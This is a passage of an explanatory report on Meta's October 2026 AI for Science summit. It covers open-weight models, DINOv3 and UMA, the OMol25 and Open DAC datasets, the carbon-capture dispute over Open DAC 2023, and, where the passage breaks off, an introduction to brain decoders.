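# Meta's Open Source AI for Science Summit of October 2026 and the evidence behind it

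## The summit, its host and the meaning of "open"

The Open Source AI for Science Summit was a two-day meeting on the use of openly released AI models in research. Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, held it in Menlo Park, California, in October 2026. Meta's research group, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), hosted guests from universities, hospitals and industry. The summit covered healthcare, neuroscience, chemistry, materials science and mathematics. In November, Meta published highlights of the summit on its research blog and a press release about medical research.

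The release, *Researchers Are Using Meta's Open-Weight AI Models to Transform Medicine*, came out on November 26. In it, Meta described three projects and said it had interviewed the researchers at the summit. Peter DeBlieux of Louisiana State University is developing a virtual-reality coach for medical procedures, Pierre Bourdillon of the Rothschild Hospital Foundation is trying to find where in the brain epilepsy starts, and Wolfgang Pernice of Columbia University studies how rare diseases show up in microscope images of cells. Together, the projects use several of Meta's models, including DINOv3, which turns images into numerical descriptions, SAM 3, which outlines objects in images, and Brain2Qwerty v2, which reconstructs text from brain recordings.

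The release contains no programme, list of speakers or attendance figure, and Meta did not mention launching any model at the event. The three were interviewed at the summit, but the release doesn't show whether any of them presented their work there. It doesn't link any person or result in chemistry, materials science or mathematics to the summit. Meta has published a good deal of work in those fields, which outsiders can examine.

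All three medical groups have a stake in the relationship with Meta. The company wrote that it gives its academic partners funding and access to models, and that the researchers adapt the models independently. On October 29 Meta had announced $2 million in grants for work at five US universities, including Louisiana State. None of this makes the research bad, but Meta chose whom to feature, and a press release is unlikely to include teams that tried the same models and gave up.

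### How FAIR came to hold such meetings

Meta, then called Facebook, founded FAIR in 2013. Kristin Lauter (2025), then FAIR's senior director, described the group's history in *Enabling Scientific Breakthroughs with Open Source AI Releases*, presented at a University of Texas System symposium on AI in healthcare. She listed labs in Menlo Park, Seattle, New York, Montreal, Pittsburgh, Paris and London. Her first major example of openness was PyTorch, a software library for building and training neural networks, which FAIR introduced in 2016. Much of the world's AI research now runs on it, including research by Meta's competitors. Nobody disputes that PyTorch is open source, since anyone can read, change and share its code.

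Models came later, and their use is harder to measure. A month after the Texas symposium, in a talk for the French medical research institute INSERM, Lauter (2025) reported a billion downloads of Meta's Llama language models and 230,000 of CM3Leon, a model that generates text and images. These numbers show that the models are available and in demand, but they are a weaker measure of use than they may seem. A download is a file transfer, and a computing cluster that fetches a fresh copy for every job can add thousands to the count without adding a user.

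In the same talk, Lauter gave three reasons for releasing models openly: more people can look for risks, broader access speeds up innovation in the economy, and scientists can adapt a model to their own needs. The case for a science summit depends almost entirely on the third reason.

Meta has described FAIR's main purpose as "advanced machine intelligence" rather than science, and said on its page about the group that this would speed up the company's future products. Meta's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Artificial Intelligence* places FAIR inside Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that makes the company's Muse models. Some of the tools offered to scientists are therefore by-products. DINOv3 and SAM 3, for example, are general image models that cell biologists also find useful. FAIR built others for science from the start, such as the Universal Model for Atoms (UMA), which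 Meta released in May 2025 and which predicts how atoms in molecules and materials interact.

Before the Menlo Park summit, Meta held a similar one in Austin, Texas, which it called its "inaugural" Open Source AI Summit for Advancing Scientific Discovery. Kevin Chan described it in *Openly shared AI tools are transforming medicine. chemistry and more*. Scientists and other academics came for discussions, workshops and demonstrations of research that open models had made possible. According to Chan, Meta wanted to bring the people who build open AI closer to the people who do science. That purpose sounds much like the 2026 summit's, and the same caution applies, because a company that invites people to demonstrate what its tools made possible will mostly hear about successes.

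### What a hospital gets when it downloads a model

The rest of this report uses a few technical terms that are easier to follow with an example. Suppose a hospital wants software that flags possible tumours in chest scans. Its radiologists have labelled 2,000 scans as "tumour" or "no tumour", but that is far too few to train a large image model from scratch, so the hospital downloads an existing one.

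Most of a released model is a very long list of numbers, called **weights** or parameters. A scan enters the model as a grid of brightness values. The model multiplies those values by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function, and repeats this through many layers to produce an output. A fairly short program sets the order of these operations, but the weights determine what they compute, so the same program with random weights produces noise.

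Training is the search for good weights. The developer starts with random values, runs an example through the model and computes a loss *L*, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Then every weight *w* moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The derivative ∂*L*/∂*w* measures how a small change in that weight affects the loss, and η is a small constant that sets the step size. A developer repeats this update over millions or billions of examples. This repetition is the expensive part, and a hospital that downloads the finished weights doesn't have to pay for it.

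How practical the download is depends on its size. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported that Muse Glimmer, one of the models the Louisiana team uses, has 30 billion parameters. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, the file is 60 gigabytes. Muse Spark Open, the largest model Meta released around the time of the summit, has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at any one step, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It takes up about 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 400 gigabytes at half a byte. Meta advertised it for Apple's most powerful desktop computers, but a typical radiologist's computer is less powerful. Image models are much smaller, and the hospital can run most versions of DINOv3 on one ordinary graphics card.

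DINOv3 is a **foundation model**, meaning Meta trained it once on a broad collection of images so that others could adapt it to many tasks. It cuts an image into small square patches and produces a list of numbers for each patch, plus one list for the whole image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and in one mid-sized version of the model each list has 1,024 numbers. Patches with similar content get similar lists. DINOv3 doesn't diagnose anything itself, but other software can use the lists to sort images, find odd ones or mark out regions. SAM 3 does segmentation directly, marking which pixels belong to which object.

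Nobody labelled the images that DINOv3 learned from. Meta used **self-supervised learning**, in which the training signal comes from the raw data themselves, and Meta (2026) used this very model to explain the method in a July post about work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In the DINO family, two copies of the network process different crops of the same picture. Training adjusts the first copy so that its output matches the output of the second. The second copy follows slowly. If θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the weights of the two copies, the update after each step is

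θ₂ ← *m* · θ₂ + (1 − *m*) · θ₁

where *m* is a number just below 1. One crop may show a dog's ear and another its back, and the only way for the outputs to match is for the network to pick up on what the crops have in common. There is a cheap way to cheat, which is to give the same output for every picture ever taken, so the method also includes a step that forces the outputs to spread out.

This matters for a hospital because it has plenty of scans but few labels, since a radiologist has to make each one. With a self-supervised model, the hospital needs labels only at the end, for the specific task.

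That last stage is **fine-tuning**, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The hospital runs the same update rule as before, but starts from Meta's weights instead of random ones and uses its own scans. It can also leave the downloaded weights unchanged and train only a small classifier on top. For a yes-or-no answer, the classifier needs only 1,025 numbers, one for each of the 1,024 in the image's list plus a constant, so a thousand labelled scans can be enough to train it. But the classifier can only use information already in the list. Meta trained DINOv3 mainly on everyday photographs, and if the model's output contains no information about a faint shadow on a lung, no classifier can detect it. Full fine-tuning can fix that, but there is a risk that a large model memorises a small dataset.

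To find out whether any of this worked, the hospital needs a **benchmark**, a fixed set of test problems with known answers. Say it kept 1,000 of its labelled scans out of the training, and 50 of them show a tumour. A program that answers "no tumour" every time gets 95 per cent of these right but finds no tumours. A better measure is how many of the 50 tumours the model finds, together with how many false alarms it raises. If it finds 46, the rate is 92 per cent, but with only 50 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 81 to 97 per cent. And if scans of the same patient ended up in both the training set and the test set, the model may have recognised the patient rather than the tumour. These problems come up with most of the numbers that developers, including Meta, publish about their models.

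### Open-weight and open source

So far the hospital has needed the weights, code to run them, and permission to do so. An **open-weight model** is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer has published the training data.

Open weights are already very useful to a hospital. Carly Strasser (2026), in *Revisiting Open Science in the Age of AI*, points out that researchers can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending any data to the big AI companies. Patient scans can therefore stay in the hospital. The hospital's copy of the weights also stays the same, so it can repeat an analysis a year later with the same model. That becomes impossible if the model runs only on a company's servers and the company updates or retires it.

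With only the weights, the hospital cannot check what data the model was trained on. Suppose the model scores very well on a public collection of chest scans. If those scans were among the training images, the score means little, but the hospital can't find out whether they were by inspecting the model's billion numbers. It also can't find out that way whether nearly all the training images came from a few rich countries. Nor can it retrain the model from scratch with one thing changed, which is how a scientist would normally establish cause and effect.

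The term **open source** implies more. The usual standard is the Open Source AI Definition, version 1.0, released in 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has long maintained the definition of open source software. Under it, everyone must be free to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must also provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

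The definition does not require developers to publish the training data itself. This was a compromise, since a hospital that trains a model on patient records can hardly publish them, and some free-software advocates rejected it as too weak. The argument continues. *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a November blog post by the Open Source Initiative, reports on the first in a series of gatherings about the definition's future, which the organisation hosted two years after releasing version 1.0.

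A typical Meta release falls short of this standard. DINOv3, for example, is an open-weight model that Meta published with its code, including code for training, which is more than many companies release. But Meta wrote its own licence for the model, which prohibits some uses, including military ones, so people are not free to use it for any purpose. Meta has also withheld the training images, about 1.7 billion of them. A hospital that wants to find tumours may never notice these limits, but a researcher who wants to know why the model does badly on some patients soon will.

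Meta uses "open-source" and "open-weight" inconsistently. Its July post about the Berkeley laboratory called DINOv3 and SAM 3 "open-source foundation models". Its November release called the same two models "open-weight" but, a few paragraphs later, gave the event's name as the Open Source AI for Science Summit. Journalists also mix the terms. On the day Meta launched Muse Glimmer, SiliconANGLE put "open-source" in its headline, while Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) described the new release as open-weight and, in the same sentence, reported Mark Zuckerberg's call for lower US barriers to "open-source" models. "Open-weight" is the accurate term in most of these cases, and it is the safer reading wherever Meta calls a model "open source".

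### What each kind of evidence can show

The summit's premise is that open models like these help scientists. The evidence for this takes very different forms, and weak evidence can easily seem convincing.

Benchmarks are the most common. They are good for comparing models, because every model faces the same problems and anyone with the weights can rerun the test. What they leave open is whether the test resembles the work. In chemistry there is a further twist, because the answer key itself usually comes from a computer. Developers train and test models against density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximate method for calculating the energy of a molecule or material from quantum mechanics. The error a chemist cares about is the gap between the model and nature, and that gap obeys

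|model − nature| ≤ |model − DFT| + |DFT − nature|

A benchmark of this type measures only the first term on the right, so a model could score perfectly and still reproduce every error in DFT.

Experiments with volunteers are more realistic than tests in which another program supplies the answers. If a model reconstructs sentences from the brain activity of people it had no part in choosing, under conditions the researchers wrote down, it can do so for those people under those conditions. The main limitation is usually who took part. Scanning time is expensive and groups tend to be small, so one or two participants whose brain activity is unusually easy to decode can raise the average. If all the volunteers were healthy, the result is at best a reason to try the method on patients who can't speak, whose brain signals may look quite different.

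Then there are reports of use, in which a laboratory says that it has adopted a model and finds it helpful. These reports are worth taking seriously, because a tool that a busy lab keeps using for a year has proved usable despite messy data, broken equipment and impatient students, which no benchmark tests for. But they rarely include a comparison. For the invented hospital, the useful experiment would be to have radiologists read one set of scans with the software and a similar set without it, and count the missed tumours in each. A report that the radiologists like the software doesn't show whether they miss fewer tumours with it. The developer also usually decides which reports the public gets to read.

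Mathematics is an exception because a correct proof settles its theorem no matter who paid for it. Four weeks before the university grants, Meta's *Solving Open Research Problems Together* (2026) presented six papers that mathematicians had written with the help of the company's Muse Spark models. It contrasted competition problems, which already have solutions, with open research, which has no answer key. This difference makes a new proof better evidence of ability than a high score on old exams. But the six papers don't show how reliable the models are, since calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many problems the mathematicians tried and dropped. Nor can readers tell from a finished proof how much of the thinking was the mathematicians' own.

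The six papers also have little to do with openness, since a closed model would have worked just as well for the mathematicians. They used Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2 through Meta's regular website, as any member of the public could. Meta didn't publish the weights of Muse Spark Open until October 15, about two weeks after it presented the papers.

The remaining evidence is descriptions of projects under way, which Meta offered in its November release. They can show that a serious researcher thinks a model is worth building on and that the model is open enough for them to adapt, but not that patients are better off. Meta called all of the featured work "early-stage".

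## Chemistry and materials models tested against computed physics

A chemist can find out whether a gas will stick to a metal surface, or whether a solvent will break down inside a battery, by running an experiment or calculating the answer. Meta's chemistry models approximate the calculation in less time. Nearly all of the tests that Meta has published compare the models' answers with those of a slower computer program.

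### What density functional theory computes

The slower program usually runs density functional theory (DFT). The user supplies the atoms and their positions, and the program calculates how the electrons spread around the nuclei and the arrangement's total energy. Comparing energies answers many practical questions. For example, a gas molecule sticks to a surface if the two have less energy together than apart.

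Quantum mechanics describes electrons with a wave function, which has three coordinates for every electron. Water has ten electrons, so a table of its wave function with only ten points along each coordinate would need 10³⁰ entries. DFT avoids this by working with the electron density ρ(r), the number of electrons per unit of volume at each point r. The density has three coordinates however many electrons there are. Leaving aside the repulsion between the nuclei, which is easy to compute, the energy is

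*E*[ρ] = *T*[ρ] + ∫ *v*(r) ρ(r) d³r + *J*[ρ] + *E*xc[ρ]

*T* is the kinetic energy the electrons would have if they moved independently, the integral gives their attraction to the nuclei, and *J* is the average repulsion between them. *E*xc, the exchange-correlation energy, covers everything else. The formula would be exact if anyone knew *E*xc, but nobody does, so every practical calculation uses an approximation, which chemists call a functional. PBE is common in materials science and takes relatively little computation. ωB97M-V takes far more and is among the most accurate for molecules.

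Computing time rises steeply with the number of atoms. To get *T*, the program represents the electrons by wave-like functions (orbitals) and has to keep each orbital mathematically independent of all the others. The number of pairs of orbitals grows with the square of the number of atoms, and the work per pair also grows with the number of atoms, so the total work grows roughly with the cube. Twice as many atoms take about eight times as long, and 350 atoms take about 343 times as long as 50. The program then repeats the whole cycle until the density stops changing.

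### Replacing the calculation with a learned function

An **interatomic potential** leaves out the electrons. It is a function that gives the energy directly from the atom types *Z* and positions r, and the force on atom *i* follows from how the energy changes when that atom moves:

*E* = *f*(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ, r₁, …, rₙ),  F*ᵢ* = −∇*ᵢE*

Chemists have written such functions by hand for decades. A bond near its natural length behaves like a spring, with energy ½*kx*² when it is stretched by *x*. With *k* = 30 electronvolts (eV) per square ångström, a stretch of 0.1 ångström adds 0.15 eV of energy and produces a restoring force of 3 eV per ångström. But a bond modeled this way can never break, so a formula like this cannot describe a chemical reaction. Machine-learned potentials replace the hand-written formula with a neural network that has millions of adjustable weights.

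The network learns from DFT. Each calculation on *N* atoms yields one energy and 3*N* force components, so a snapshot of 50 atoms supplies 151 numbers to match. Sriram, Brabson and colleagues (2025), in *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks*, trained their potentials by minimising the loss

*L* = λ_E Σ*ᵢ* |*Êᵢ* − *Eᵢ*| + λ_F Σ*ᵢⱼ* |F̂*ᵢⱼ* − F*ᵢⱼ*|² / 3*Nᵢ*

Hats mark the network's predictions, *i* indexes the snapshots, and *j* indexes the atoms in each snapshot. The constants λ_E and λ_F set the relative weights of the energies and forces.

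The simulation uses these forces to move every atom forward by one time step, usually about a femtosecond, and then evaluates the potential again. Simulating a nanosecond therefore takes about a million steps. Over that many steps, it matters that the forces are the slope of a single energy function. A network that outputs forces separately is quicker to train, but its forces may not quite agree with its energies, which can make the simulated molecule heat up or cool down for no physical reason.

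### The Open Molecules 2025 dataset

A potential can only be as broad as its training data, and before 2025 the large molecular datasets covered mostly small, neutral organic molecules. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger dataset from a project led by Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It contains more than 140 million DFT calculations at the ωB97M-V level and covers 83 elements and systems of up to 350 atoms, averaging about 50.

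The snapshots come from four main areas of chemistry. For biomolecules, the team cut small pieces, such as the pocket where a drug binds, out of known protein, DNA and RNA structures and ran short simulations to vary the atoms' positions. For metal complexes, software attached randomly chosen chemical groups to metal atoms. For electrolytes, the salty liquids inside batteries and cells, the team simulated boxes of liquid and cut out each ion with its surroundings. The fourth area, main-group molecules, includes reactions and compounds of heavier elements. The team also recalculated several older datasets at the new level of accuracy.

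Many snapshots are deliberately unnatural. The team stretched and squeezed clusters of molecules, added or removed electrons, and pushed atoms together with an artificial force until they reacted. Simulations eventually produce unusual arrangements, and a potential trained only on molecules in ordinary arrangements may give meaningless results for them.

All this took 6.6 billion processor core-hours. Meta ran nearly all of it on its own servers when they would otherwise have been idle. According to Berkeley Lab's announcement of the dataset, these were periods when part of the world was asleep and not browsing Instagram and Facebook. A university could hardly have afforded this much computing, which is the best argument for having a company like Meta produce such data.

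Berkeley Lab's rounder figures, six billion core-hours and over 100 million calculations, give about 60 core-hours per calculation, while the final figures give about 47. The lab also wrote that potentials trained on DFT data can produce predictions of the same quality 10,000 times faster, which would cut 60 core-hours to about 22 core-seconds. At those speeds, checking a million molecules on a 1,000-core cluster would take almost seven years with DFT and six hours with the potential.

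In practice, potentials like these run on graphics chips (GPUs), which makes a single speed-up figure less meaningful. Meta's newest small model processes 100 atoms about 53 times a second on an Nvidia H100. Dividing 216,000 core-seconds by 1/53 of a GPU-second gives a ratio of more than 11 million, but this compares a whole GPU, an expensive device with thousands of arithmetic units, with a single core, a small part of a server processor. If an hour on the GPU costs as much as an hour on 100 cores, the ratio falls to about 115,000. It would fall further against DFT software that itself runs on GPUs, or against a functional that needs less computation. The ratio also depends on the size of the molecule, because computing time grows much faster with size for DFT than for the model. The gain is enormous on any of these measures, but it varies too much to quote to two significant figures.

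### How one model covers molecules and materials

Meta released the Universal Model for Atoms (UMA) on the same day as Open Molecules 2025, under its own licence. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues trained it on close to 500 million structures from five datasets (*UMA*, 2025). Besides Open Molecules, these are Open Materials 2024 (inorganic materials), Open Catalyst 2020 (molecules on catalyst surfaces), Open Molecular Crystals 2025 (solids made of whole molecules) and Open DAC 2025 (gases inside porous materials). Meta had been building this family of datasets for five years, and it is still growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists Open Catalyst 2025, which is not among UMA's five and contains 7.8 million calculations on surfaces in contact with liquids.

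UMA is a graph neural network whose nodes are atoms. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that depends on its element. In each of several rounds, the network updates an atom's list using the lists, distances and directions of all atoms within 6 ångströms. It then turns the final lists into a total energy. Its design guarantees that rotating a molecule leaves the energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. An atom in a dense material has only about 50 neighbours within 6 ångströms, however large the sample, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of atoms rather than to its cube.

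The harder problem is that the five datasets don't all use the same DFT settings. Open Materials uses the PBE functional and Open Molecules uses ωB97M-V, and the two give different energies for the same atoms. UMA therefore takes an extra input, the "task", which selects the dataset whose DFT settings it should imitate. It also takes the total charge and the spin, a measure of how many electrons are unpaired. A user picks the molecules task for a drug molecule and the materials task for a steel. There may be no obviously right choice for a problem that spans two areas.

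To give one network enough capacity for all five tasks without slowing it down, Wood and colleagues used what they call a mixture of linear experts. An ordinary layer multiplies its input *x* by one matrix of weights. Here there are several matrices *W*ₖ, and the layer blends them in proportions αₖ:

*y* = Σₖ αₖ(*W*ₖ*x*) = (Σₖ αₖ*W*ₖ)*x* = *W\*x*

The proportions depend on the elements present, the charge, the spin and the task, but not on where the atoms are. None of these inputs changes during a typical simulation, so the program can compute *W\** once at the start and then run as fast as an ordinary small network. The medium model, UMA-M, has 1.4 billion parameters but uses about 50 million for any one structure. In Meta's experiments, a small network that handled all the tasks without the blending did worse than separate specialised networks, while the version with 32 experts roughly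 matched them.

### How close the models come to DFT

In March 2026, Wood and colleagues updated the paper with a new small model, UMA-S-1.2. The table compares the average errors of UMA-S-1.2 and UMA-M-1.1 on structures held out from training with the accuracy the same team considers useful in practice. All figures are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), and 43 meV is about one kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol).

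| Test, with DFT as the answer key | UMA-S-1.2 | UMA-M-1.1 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inorganic crystals, energy per atom | 17.4 | 18.2 | 10–20 |
| High-entropy alloys, energy per atom | 17.2 | 21.9 | 10–20 |
| Molecules on unfamiliar catalyst surfaces, adsorption energy | 64.5 | 45.5 | 100 |
| Molecules of new composition, total energy | 44.2 | 59.9 | 43 |
| Protein fragments containing metals, total energy | 78.9 | 55.0 | 43 |
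| Molecular crystals, energy per atom | 1.01 | 0.84 | 1–3 |
| Porous frameworks with unfamiliar parts, adsorption energy | 302.5 | 294.1 | 100 |

These results are impressive for most of chemistry. The catalysis errors are around 80 per cent lower than those of earlier models. On a harder catalysis test, finding the most stable position for a molecule on a surface, UMA-M succeeded in 72 per cent of cases, against 61 per cent for the previous best model. The protein result is also notable, because Open Molecules excludes metal-containing proteins from its training data to test whether a model can do well without training on them. The porous frameworks are the exception. Their errors are about three times the target, and these materials caused the problems described below.

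"Chemical accuracy" conventionally means an error of about 1 kcal/mol. The balance between two states depends on exp(−Δ*E*/*kT*), and *kT* is about 0.59 kcal/mol at room temperature, so an error of 1 kcal/mol shifts the predicted balance by a factor of about five. In the evaluations by Levine and colleagues, UMA-S-1.2 had an error of 0.09 kcal/mol when comparing different shapes of the same molecule. Its error was 4.08 kcal/mol for adding or removing an electron and 5.69 kcal/mol for the energy gap between two spin states of a metal complex. An error of 5.69 kcal/mol shifts the balance by a factor of nearly 15,000. Larger models improved only modestly on the spin gaps, and Levine and colleagues concluded that making models bigger won't be enough. Chemists who work on iron enzymes or light-absorbing metal complexes should probably keep running DFT.

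### What agreement with DFT leaves open

Models inherit some well-known errors from DFT. For example, the Open DAC calculations use PBE without a common correction for metal atoms, and PBE overestimates how strongly gases bind to exposed metal sites. In Open DAC 2025, Sriram and colleagues advised caution with results for oxygen in particular, because its binding depends on spin states that they could not explore across thousands of materials.

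UMA can also miss interactions between distant atoms. It passes information only between atoms less than 6 ångströms apart. A chain of atoms can carry the information further, but if there is nothing between two groups of atoms, the model leaves out any interaction between them, as Wood and colleagues acknowledge. Such interactions can be strong. Two opposite unit charges 7 ångströms apart in a vacuum, for example, attract each other with an energy of about 2 eV, or 47 kcal/mol. On molecular clusters pulled apart beyond 6 ångströms, the 2026 version had an error of 0.74 kcal/mol, down from 4.49 for the previous version.

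The Open Molecules training data has no radioactive elements beyond bismuth, no polymers, and few compounds with several metal atoms. A potential trained on it still returns an energy for these, just as it does for a simple molecule like ethanol.

Low errors on single snapshots don't guarantee a good simulation, since one badly wrong force in a million steps can break a molecule apart. *UniFFBench* (2025), an outside evaluation, tested universal potentials, including UMA, against experimental measurements. The time per simulation step varied by a factor of four between models, but the gap in practical efficiency grew to more than 53-fold once the evaluators accounted for simulations that failed to finish.

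Finally, an energy calculation of this kind does not show that a chemist can make the substance. A structure calculated to be stable may have no known synthesis route, or may decompose in damp air.

### The dispute over carbon-capture materials

All of this became a public argument over Open DAC 2023. Direct air capture (DAC) removes carbon dioxide from ordinary air. Carbon dioxide makes up only about 420 parts per million of air, so a useful material has to bind it strongly without filling up with water first. Metal-organic frameworks (MOFs) are promising candidates. They are crystals in which organic linkers join metal atoms or clusters into a scaffold with tiny pores, and chemists can vary the parts in a vast number of ways.

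For *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery* (2023), Sriram, Choi and colleagues at Meta, Georgia Tech and Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran more than 38 million DFT calculations on over 8,400 MOFs containing carbon dioxide, water or both. They took most of the structures from CoRE MOF, a public database of frameworks that laboratories had reported making. In the journal version (2024), they flagged a MOF as interesting if it bound carbon dioxide by more than 0.5 eV (about 48 kilojoules per mole) and bound it more strongly than water. Of 5,079 defect-free MOFs, 135 met both criteria, whereas an earlier screening with hand-written potentials had found none.

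The paper's comparison with another group's screening already hinted at trouble. That group had also used DFT for its best candidates. Seventeen of those candidates were in the new dataset, and none met the new criteria.

Xin Jin and Berend Smit of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne and Susana Garcia of Heriot-Watt University then tried to reproduce the binding energies. They reported two problems in *Correspondence on “The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery”* (2025).

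One problem was the structures themselves. Checking software flagged about 40 per cent of the CoRE MOF structures behind the dataset as electrically charged, although the real crystals must be neutral. Typically, hydrogen atoms were missing, or someone had deleted a charged solvent molecule while cleaning up the file. DFT will still produce a neutral, converged result for such a structure, but that result describes a material that nobody has made.

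The other problem was a subtraction. The binding energy is

*E*_bind = *E*(framework + gas) − *E*(empty framework) − *E*(gas)

and the first two terms are huge compared with their difference. Take an invented framework with an energy of −1,000.0 eV when empty and −1,023.7 eV with a carbon dioxide molecule whose own energy is −23.0 eV. The binding energy comes out at −0.7 eV, which passes the test. But suppose the gas molecule has nudged the framework into a better arrangement that the original optimisation missed. Take the gas out, let the atoms settle again, and the empty framework has an energy of −1,000.4 eV. The true binding energy is only −0.3 eV, and the material fails. The remaining 0.4 eV came from the framework relaxing and had nothing to do with carbon dioxide.

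Jin and colleagues discarded the charged structures, re-optimised each empty framework after removing the water or carbon dioxide, and used the lowest energy they found. They used the same functional as Meta's team, and their energies for individual structures agreed well with Meta's. But their binding energies for carbon dioxide lay between −50 and −10 kilojoules per mole, the usual experimental range, while the Open DAC values for the same set ran from −100 to +75. Only one MOF met the requirements, and it wasn't among the 135. The comparison removed any reason to trust the list, though it can't rule out every candidate because it left out large frameworks and those with unpaired electrons.

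The Financial Times' *Meta’s AI climate tool raised false hope of CO₂ removal, scientists say* brought the dispute to a wider audience. "I wish they had computed a bit less and thought a bit more," Smit told the newspaper. Meta replied that the calculations were valid and useful for training models. It said it had called the materials only promising and worth closer inspection, and that the authors had disclosed that some structures were implausible. A.J. Medford of Georgia Tech, a co-author, said the critics had missed the point, because the team hadn't set out to identify new materials conclusively.

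Meta is right about the disclosure, since Jin and colleagues themselves note that the original paper mentioned both the flaws in the database and the risk that gas molecules would push frameworks into lower-energy arrangements. Medford's defence is weaker, because readers could fairly take the list of materials as a finding. The abstract of the 2023 preprint said the dataset had identified "a large number of MOFs with promising properties", and a Georgia Tech post that Meta (2024) republished said the project aimed to speed up direct air capture and significantly reduce its cost.

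The dispute also shows that a benchmark can miss errors in its own reference data. The official Open DAC 2023 test measured how closely models trained on the dataset predicted its binding energies. If the reference energy of an empty framework was wrong, a model could get a perfect score only by reproducing the error. People noticed the problem only when they redid the physics calculations.

### What Open DAC 2025 changed

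The successor dataset appeared in August 2025. *The Open DAC 2025 Dataset for Sorbent Discovery in Direct Air Capture* (2025) first gave a total of nearly 70 million calculations in its abstract, but the current version gives nearly 60 million, on about 15,000 MOFs. The dataset adds nitrogen and oxygen to the carbon dioxide and water covered before. Most importantly, Sriram and colleagues now re-optimise the empty framework after every completed calculation with a gas and use the lowest energy available. They also applied this method to the 2023 data, which weakened the typical binding energy by more than 0.1 eV, and they tell readers to use the new values instead of the original ones. The paper's acknowledgements thank Jin, Garcia and Smit.

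The team also corrected errors caused by a numerical shortcut. DFT for a repeating crystal samples the electron waves at a set of points, and the 2023 work used a single point for every MOF. In a check of 100 random systems, about 7 per cent were off by more than 0.2 eV. The team recomputed the first and last frame of each optimisation with more points and applied the average correction to the frames in between. This cut the error to around 0.01 eV with less than 1 per cent of the computation of a full rerun.

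The two sides still disagree about the charged structures. Sriram and colleagues kept the flagged MOFs in the full dataset and offered a filtered version without them, arguing that it is unclear how reliable the automatic checks are and that their DFT cells are neutral in any case. Keeping these structures is reasonable for training, because a model can still learn valid physics from the energy of an odd arrangement of atoms, but a structure with missing hydrogens is useless for choosing a material to make.

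The bad structures may do harm even when used only for training. In *Comparing Classical and Machine Learning Force Fields for Modeling Deformation*, Brabson, Medford and Sholl (2025) built a test of about 60 cases in which MOFs can change shape around a carbon dioxide or water molecule. On this test, a model trained on the filtered data scored an *R*² of 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The same type of model trained on the full data scored −1.26. On the main benchmark, though, the model trained on the full data did slightly better, with an average adsorption error of 0.077 eV against 0.080. The deformation test is small, but anyone choosing between the two models by their main benchmark scores would have picked the one that did far worse on it.

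Other work suggests that the underlying problems are common in this field. *LitMOF* (2025) screened MOFs for direct air capture before and after correcting structural errors. With the original structures, 1,945 MOFs bound carbon dioxide strongly enough, and 192 of those also preferred it sufficiently to water. With the corrected structures, only 1,446 bound it strongly enough, but 282 met both criteria. The errors had therefore created false candidates and hidden real ones. *Generalized Machine Learning Potentials for Predicting Low-Pressure Water Adsorption* described an aluminium-based framework whose structure in a public database was supposedly its lowest-energy one. When the researchers simulated it with their own potential, it shifted to a different arrangement.

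### Measurements and new materials

Open DAC 2025 does include one direct comparison with experiment. Sriram and colleagues predicted Henry coefficients, which measure how much gas a material takes up at very low pressure. The calculation places a gas molecule at random positions in the pores and averages exp(−*E*/*kT*), so it tests the model's predictions throughout the pore, not just at the best binding site. For carbon dioxide in three well-known MOFs, UMA-M's average error was 0.0145 eV, which puts the coefficient off by a factor of about 1.8. A hand-written potential from 1992 had an error of 0.0299 eV, a factor of about 3.2. Laboratories that measured the same material differed by 0.016 eV on average, so for carbon dioxide UMA-M was about as accurate as the measurements could confirm.

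For nitrogen, however, UMA-M's error of 0.0286 eV was worse than the old potential's 0.0190 eV. UMA's training data had included no nitrogen gas in MOFs. A model that the same team trained on the filtered Open DAC 2025 data, which does include it, had an error of 0.0136 eV. The three materials are easy cases because they are rigid and weakly binding, and three are too few to support a firm conclusion. But the result fits the rest of the evidence, in which the models do well near their training data and can be less accurate than much simpler methods elsewhere.

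Finding a new material is a bigger claim, and there is little to support it so far. Meta's *Sharing new breakthroughs and artifacts supporting molecular property prediction* (2025), published when the company released UMA, suggested that development times for molecules and materials could become shorter. The papers on Open Molecules, UMA and Open DAC report calculations and comparisons with published measurements, but no new substance that a laboratory made based on a model's prediction and found to work. The one MOF that passed the screening by Jin and colleagues is also a computed candidate.

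Stanford HAI also found that, across AI for science, the list of experimentally confirmed discoveries "remains short". It says this is because experiments are slow and expensive, and scientists won't spend a year testing a suggestion without good reason to believe it. Meta is working on this problem with Numat, a company that makes MOFs. Matt Uyttendaele, a director at FAIR and a co-author of the 2023 dataset, said that Numat's experimental findings could help researchers check and improve their predictions.

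## Brain models tested on volunteers

Meta could calculate the right answers for its chemistry models, but it needs recordings of people for its brain models, and these are noisy and slow to collect.

The models are either decoders or encoders. A **decoder**, such as Meta's Brain2Qwerty, uses a recording of someone's brain activity to infer what the person was typing, hearing or seeing. An **encoder**, such as Meta's TRIBE v2, predicts the brain activity that a film or spoken story will produce.

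### What the scanners measure

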